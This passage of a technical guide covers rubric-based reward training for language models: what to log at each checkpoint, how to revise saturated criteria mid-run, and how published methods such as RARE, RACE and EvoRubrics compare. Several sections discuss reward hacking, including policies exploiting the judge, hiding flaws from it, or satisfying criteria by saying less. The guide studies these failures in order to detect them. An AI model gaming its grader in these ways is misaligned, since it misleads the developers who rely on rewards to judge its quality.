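Their experiments support the emphasis on top answers. They had GPT-4.1 refine rubrics by looking for differences between two answers from either a strong model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a weaker one (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the refined rubrics. Against a fixed opponent, policies trained with rubrics from the strong pairs won 36.8% of comparisons on general prompts and 26.5% on medical ones, compared with 33.5% and 22.4% for rubrics from the weaker pairs. The team deliberately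 used GPT-4.1 to judge these comparisons too, so that differences in taste between the judge and the rubric writer wouldn't affect the results, but the gains may be smaller with other judges.

A developer can measure accuracy at the top by sampling 16 answers to a prompt and keeping the four with the highest training reward and the four with the highest reference score. Using both scores helps catch hacked answers that the training judge overrates and good ones it underrates. Accuracy is the share of clearly separated pairs of kept answers that the training reward orders correctly. As when choosing the best checkpoint, the panel should grade the kept answers again before the comparison.

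### What to log at each checkpoint

The first four rows of the table need almost nothing beyond storage. The others need extra grading, which a developer can limit to a fixed set of prompts.

| Log | How to obtain it | What to check if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward and standard deviation of each group | From the rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation | A shrinking spread: measure the judge's noise |
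| Zero-variance share, tie rate, high-and-flat share | From the same rewards | Flat and high: mastery or a lenient judge. Flat and low: prompts or criteria that are too hard |
| Saturated share, with the names of the criteria | From the verdicts on each criterion | Whether the panel also gives every answer full credit |
| Variety of the answers in flat groups | Distinct word sequences and embedding distances | Low: the policy repeats itself. High: compare pairs without the rubric |
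| Reliability of a single grade | Grade about 100 groups three times, with harmless changes in presentation | Low: average several gradings, or reword the criteria that change verdict |
| τ, and the share of pairs the panel separates | Panel grades whole groups | τ falls while the panel still separates pairs: look for judge exploitation |
| Accuracy among the best answers | Panel grades the top answers from larger samples | Low: look for what the reward misses between two very good answers |

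The prompts, group size, sampling temperature and judge settings should stay the same across checkpoints. Developers who train with DAPO, which discards groups with zero variance, should compute the shares before discarding them. Otherwise the log will show no such groups, however many the policy produces.

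## Revising a reward during training and checking that it helped

When the logs show that a criterion no longer distinguishes between answers, a developer can replace it mid-run. The training reward then measures something different, so its values before and after the change aren't comparable. A drop may mean that the policy got worse, or only that the new criterion is harder to meet.

Take the original ibuprofen group, in the version where answer 4 falsely claims that food cancels ibuprofen's effect on blood pressure. All four answers meet criterion C (pharmacist or doctor). The developer replaces it with criterion F, "makes no false claim about ibuprofen", which inherits C's weight of 2:

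| Answer | Met before | Reward before | Advantage before | Met after | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 0.625 | −0.22 | A, F | 0.625 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 0.875 | 0.65 | A, B, F | 0.875 | 1.07 |
| 3 | C | 0.25 | −1.53 | F | 0.25 | −1.60 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 1.09 | A, B, D | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The mean reward falls from 0.6875 to 0.625 although no answer has changed. The revision is still an improvement, because answer 2 now has the largest advantage. But answer 4 keeps a positive advantage, so training still reinforces the false claim. F would need a weight above 3.33 to make that advantage negative.

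Removing C also leaves the advice to ask a pharmacist unscored. The developer could avoid this by keeping C and adding F. The total weight would then be 10, and every reward difference would shrink by a fifth, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the shrinkage, so the advantages would match those in the last column. Keeping a saturated criterion therefore adds only one verdict per answer.

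### How to compare a run before and after a revision

Four measurements make the comparison possible:

1. Before training, set aside prompts and choose metrics that no revision will change.
2. At each revision, grade the same answers with the old and the new rubric.
3. For an important revision, copy the checkpoint and train one copy with each rubric.
4. At later checkpoints, grade new answers against the criteria that the revision removed.

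Tian and colleagues, who trained policies to write video scripts, did all four. Their fixed test had 596 requests and twelve metrics, such as causal logic and pacing. A fixed test can still saturate. On requests for 2D animation, their best policy scored 100 out of 100 for covering the requested content, so that metric can't show any further gain. GPT-5.4 also both wrote the revisions and graded the test, which makes the test less independent.

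Grading the same answers twice splits a change in the logged reward into two parts:

$$\bar R_{\text{new}}(\text{later}) - \bar R_{\text{old}}(\text{earlier}) = \underbrace{\bar R_{\text{old}}(\text{later}) - \bar R_{\text{old}}(\text{earlier})}_{\text{change in the policy}} + \underbrace{\bar R_{\text{new}}(\text{later}) - \bar R_{\text{old}}(\text{later})}_{\text{change in the test}}$$

The team had the training judge grade newly written scripts against 1,210 replaced criteria and their replacements, at two points in training:

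| | End of first epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the old criteria | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Average score on the new criteria | 0.906 | 0.931 |

If a log switched from the old criteria to the new ones between these points, it would show the score falling from 0.943 to 0.931, even though the policy improved on both sets of criteria. The policy gained 0.014 on the old criteria, but the new criteria are harder and lower the score by 0.026. If the policy had improved on only one set, the developer would have to rely on the fixed test.

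Neither of these measurements shows whether the revision caused the improvement, since the policy might have improved just as much with the old rubric. To test this, the team split runs in two at the first revision of a rubric shared by all requests of one type. One copy of the checkpoint continued with the old rubric and the other with the new one. Both started with the same optimiser state and trained on the same prompts in the same order for 20 steps. On the fixed test, the revised rubric's average advantage grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

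The policy trained with the revised rubric did better by the end of training for all three types of video, but with only one pair of runs per type, this would happen one time in eight even if the revision made no difference. Starting both runs from the same random state doesn't remove the noise, because the two policies write different answers once their updates differ. A developer should therefore repeat the split with several random seeds.

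The fourth measurement can overstate forgetting. The method replaced criteria when all eight scripts in a group had full marks on them, but another eight from the same policy would sometimes include a failure. The share of groups in which every script had full marks on the old criteria would therefore fall below 100% even if the policy had not changed. Among groups of new scripts, it was 56.0% at the end of the first epoch. The developer can measure the effect of this selection by sampling a second group at the moment of replacement. The later rise to 66.3% is better evidence that the policy did not abandon the old requirements. Since an average can hide the loss of one important criterion, the developer should also check each safety-related criterion separately.

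### Criteria written from differences between answers

Early methods for revising rubrics during training use differences between the policy's current answers. OnlineRubrics (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, October 2025) has a language model compare pairs of answers and turn the differences into criteria. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a policy that searches the web and scientific papers before writing a report. The model that writes the rubrics receives all the answers to a prompt and the material the policy found, so it can write criteria about facts it couldn't supply on its own.

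The starting criteria apply throughout training. At each step, the writer adds criteria that reward strengths or penalise faults, and these count towards the reward immediately. The method then deletes any added criterion on which all answers scored the same and, if too many remain, keeps only those whose scores have the largest standard deviations. Without the added criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew during training. Random rewards did worse than either kind of rubric, which rules out the possibility that any reward would have produced the gains.

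A small experiment by Shao and colleagues shows how added criteria can repair a coverage failure. They repeatedly trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The starting rubric had one criterion, that the answer mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which this criterion did not penalise. After the rubric writer added penalties for the code, such answers became rarer than in a run with the starting criterion alone. Because the experiment used one request and one run of each kind, it does not show how reliably such repairs happen.

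The method's filter can undo such a repair by deleting the penalty once no answer contains code. Penalties for serious faults therefore belong among the permanent criteria.

The filter also makes the training reward harder to interpret. A yes-or-no criterion has the largest standard deviation when half of the answers meet it, so selecting for spread favours criteria of middling difficulty. The average score on these criteria may stay near the middle however much the policy improves. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward did not necessarily have the best benchmark scores, although the two usually rose together within a run. They suspect a mismatch between the training rubrics and the benchmarks. The rewards may also have been on different scales, because each run had developed its own rubrics.

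### Replacing only saturated criteria

RARE, the method of Tian and colleagues, makes smaller changes. When all eight answers to a prompt get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace that criterion. It can replace up to three at a time. Each replacement must have the same maximum score as the original and address a difference between the answers that the remaining criteria don't cover. The judge then grades the same eight answers on the new criteria, and the policy trains on the new rewards immediately.

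All other criteria and their scores stay the same, which limits how much a revision can change the reward. An answer already had full marks on the replaced criteria, so its reward can't rise, and it can fall by at most those criteria's share of the total weight. In the ibuprofen example that share is 2/8, and answer 4 lost the full 0.25.

The team compared new criteria that penalise an observed flaw, criteria that reward a desired quality, and a mixture of the two. All policies started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, and the scores are averages over four random seeds and three types of video:

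| Replacement criteria | Score on the fixed test | Gain over fixed rubrics | Separated the answers again | Later saturated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rubrics) | 71.98 | | | |
| Desired qualities | 73.96 | 1.98 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Mixture | 74.63 | 2.65 | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Observed flaws | 75.80 | 3.82 | 78.2% | 24.5% |

Targeting flaws produced similar gains for each type of video, from 3.55 to 4.02 points. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in training, also preferred scripts from the policy trained with revised rubrics to those from the policy trained with fixed rubrics. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority favoured the revised-rubric policy in 38 pairs and the other in 13. The gains were smaller in single runs on other tasks, where revised rubrics scored 8.34 against 8.26 out of 10 for writing and 4.26 against 4.15 out of 5 for general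 requests.

Flaws are plausibly the better target because ordinary rubrics give most of their weight to what an answer contains and little to what it should avoid. But the fixed test may also favour this approach. GPT-5.4 is instructed to look for defects and to withhold full marks if it finds a material one, and it also chose the flaws that the policy learned to avoid. The human comparison supports the gain over fixed rubrics, but it did not include the policy trained on desired qualities, so the only evidence that targeting flaws works better than targeting desired qualities is GPT-5.4's scores.

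The evidence for replacing criteria prompt by prompt comes from comparing complete runs with and without revisions. This comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure, but not whether any particular revision helped. The experiment that split runs in two doesn't cover this method, because it tested only shared rubrics. Over whole runs, revising the shared rubrics gained 1.08 points.

### Revising only when saturation persists

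RARE may revise a rubric whenever one group is saturated. RACE, the method of Chen and colleagues in which one model both answers prompts and writes rubrics, waits until saturation is widespread. At each step t it computes f_t, the share of groups with high and nearly equal rewards, and smooths it:

$$\hat f_t = \alpha f_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat f_{t-1}$$

When the smoothed share reaches 40%, the model switches from training on answers to training on rubrics. If α is 0.1 and the share has been steady at 20%, a single batch at 60% raises the smoothed value only to 24%, but a lasting rise to 60% triggers the switch after seven steps. Rubric training ends when the average rubric reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above that of the previous five.

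RACE also adjusts these thresholds so that answer phases last about 25 steps and rubric phases about 12. Answer phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the improving policy saturated its rubrics sooner. But RACE lowers the threshold when answer phases last longer than 25 steps, which shortens later phases even if saturation develops no faster.

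The team tested the schedule on eight benchmarks, most of them with known correct answers:

| Schedule | Average score |
|---|---|
| RACE | 73.0 |
| RACE with thresholds that never adjust | 72.1 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 |
| RACE with targets of 10 and 5 steps | 71.4 |

Choosing when to revise seems to add about 1.7 points over a fixed schedule. The last row makes this less certain, because shorter target phases removed nearly the whole gain. Nearly half of that drop comes from one benchmark, BBH, where the score fell from 72.3 to 66.4. Either the method needs careful tuning or part of the difference is noise. The scores don't depend on a judge's preferences, because the benchmarks have known answers, but the benchmarks don't measure whether open-ended answers improved.

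Chen and colleagues also report scores on RewardBench2, which tests how well a grader identifies the better answer. A conventional reward model scored 86.4 and RACE's rubrics scored 49.2, but the policy trained on that reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the lowest of all the methods compared. A developer can't judge a revised reward by its accuracy on a standard set of answers, and has to train a policy on it to find out whether it helps.

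### Training a rubric writer against the policy

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the rubric writer at every step. One language model has two sets of additional parameters, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. For each prompt it produces several answers and several rubrics, and a judge grades every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over the rubrics. The rubric writer earns reward for four properties, all with equal weight:

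- its rubric gives the answers widely spread scores
- its criteria differ from one another
- its rubric resembles the one that physicians wrote for the prompt
- answers improve on the physicians' rubric when the policy revises them with the new rubric

The last two properties anchor the writer to human standards. The team also trained a version without the anchor, in which the revised answers only had to improve on the writer's own rubric. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, in per cent. RaR-Medicine is another medical benchmark, and the FollowBench column shows how often an answer met all of the user's constraints:

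| Training reward | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Trained writer with anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Trained writer without anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

The policy had trained on other prompts from HealthBench. Without the anchor, it improved on that test but got worse on the other two. HealthBench scores alone would have made the anchor look almost unnecessary. The fixed test should therefore include tasks unlike those in training.

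Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same judge to grade answers in training and testing. They also found that an untrained rubric writer led to better policies than the physicians' fixed rubrics did, so some of the gain doesn't depend on training the writer.

### Whether revised rubrics beat fixed ones

Two of these teams also tested rival methods. Tian and colleagues adapted the *DR Tulu* method and Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which periodically rewrites a shared rubric. Ding and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics. The table compares each method with a fixed rubric in the same experiment:

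| Method | Who ran the comparison | Difference from fixed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| *DR Tulu* | Its developers | Up to +2 |
| *DR Tulu*, adapted to scripts | Tian and colleagues | −1.6 |
| MPO, adapted to scripts | Tian and colleagues | −1.2 |
| RARE, targeting flaws | Its developers | +3.8 |
| OnlineRubrics, 4B / 8B model | Ding and colleagues | −19.7 / −0.6 |
| *EvoRubrics*, 4B / 8B model | Its developers | +8.9 / +3.9 |

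Every method in the table beat fixed rubrics in its own developers' tests but did worse than fixed rubrics when a competitor tested it. Developers know how to tune their own method, and an adaptation can leave out what made the original effective. For example, the *DR Tulu* method gives its rubric writer the documents that the policy found, but the script task involves no search. The low scores of the adapted versions are therefore weak evidence against the original methods.

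These results are better evidence that revising a rubric can do harm. With the same starting model and training data, the two adapted methods did worse than fixed rubrics on average over four seeds. A developer shouldn't assume that a changing rubric is better than a good fixed one, and should include a run with the fixed rubric in any comparison.

### When variation returns without quality

A revision can make rewards vary again without making them more informative. Suppose all four ibuprofen answers meet criteria A to D, so that every reward is 1.0, and answer 4 also contains the false claim. The developer considers two replacements for C:

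| Replacement for C | Rewards of answers 1 to 4 | Standard deviation | Advantage of answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Makes no false claim about ibuprofen" | 1, 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.108 | −1.73 |
| "Names a brand of paracetamol", which only answer 4 does | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 1 | 0.108 | +1.73 |

Both replacements restore the same amount of variation, but the second one reinforces the false claim.

Methods that select criteria by the spread of their scores are exposed to this problem. If a yes-or-no criterion is so vague that the judge's grades are effectively coin tosses, its scores have the largest spread such a criterion can have on average, so a filter like the one in *DR Tulu* will tend to keep it.

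RACE has a related weakness. To train its rubric writer, it takes the answers with the highest and lowest rewards from a group that the old rubric barely separated. The rubric writer earns more reward for widening that gap and loses reward for reversing it. So if the old rubric overrated an answer, a new rubric that corrects the error counts as a failure. When all the rewards are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer the new rubric should favour.

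The version of *EvoRubrics* without an anchor rewards rubrics whose criteria the policy can quickly satisfy by revising its answers. These criteria may be useful guidance, but they may also be the easiest to exploit.

A developer can test a new criterion before relying on it:

- Grade the same answers several times. If most of the spread comes from disagreement between gradings, reword the criterion.
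- Take pairs of answers that the criterion separates and have the reference panel compare them without the rubric. The panel should usually prefer the answer that meets the criterion.
- Ask a model for the weakest answer that still meets the criterion, as in the audit before training.
- At later checkpoints, compute the exploitation rate for the new criterion alone.

The last test needs extra grading, because the exploitation rate counts only credit that an answer did not have at the previous checkpoint. A new criterion has no verdicts from that checkpoint, and treating the missing verdicts as "not met" would make all of its credit look new, so the developer should first grade the saved answers from that checkpoint on the new criterion. The rate can then help explain why a new criterion becomes saturated. In RARE, all eight scripts received full marks in the second epoch on 207 of the 846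 flaw criteria that had separated answers in the first. The policy may have learned to avoid those flaws or to hide them from the judge.

A policy can meet criteria that target flaws by saying less. For example, Answer 3 in the original group fully meets criterion F, although it only tells the patient to ask a pharmacist. After adding such criteria, the developer should therefore track the number of correct claims per answer as well as the number of false ones.
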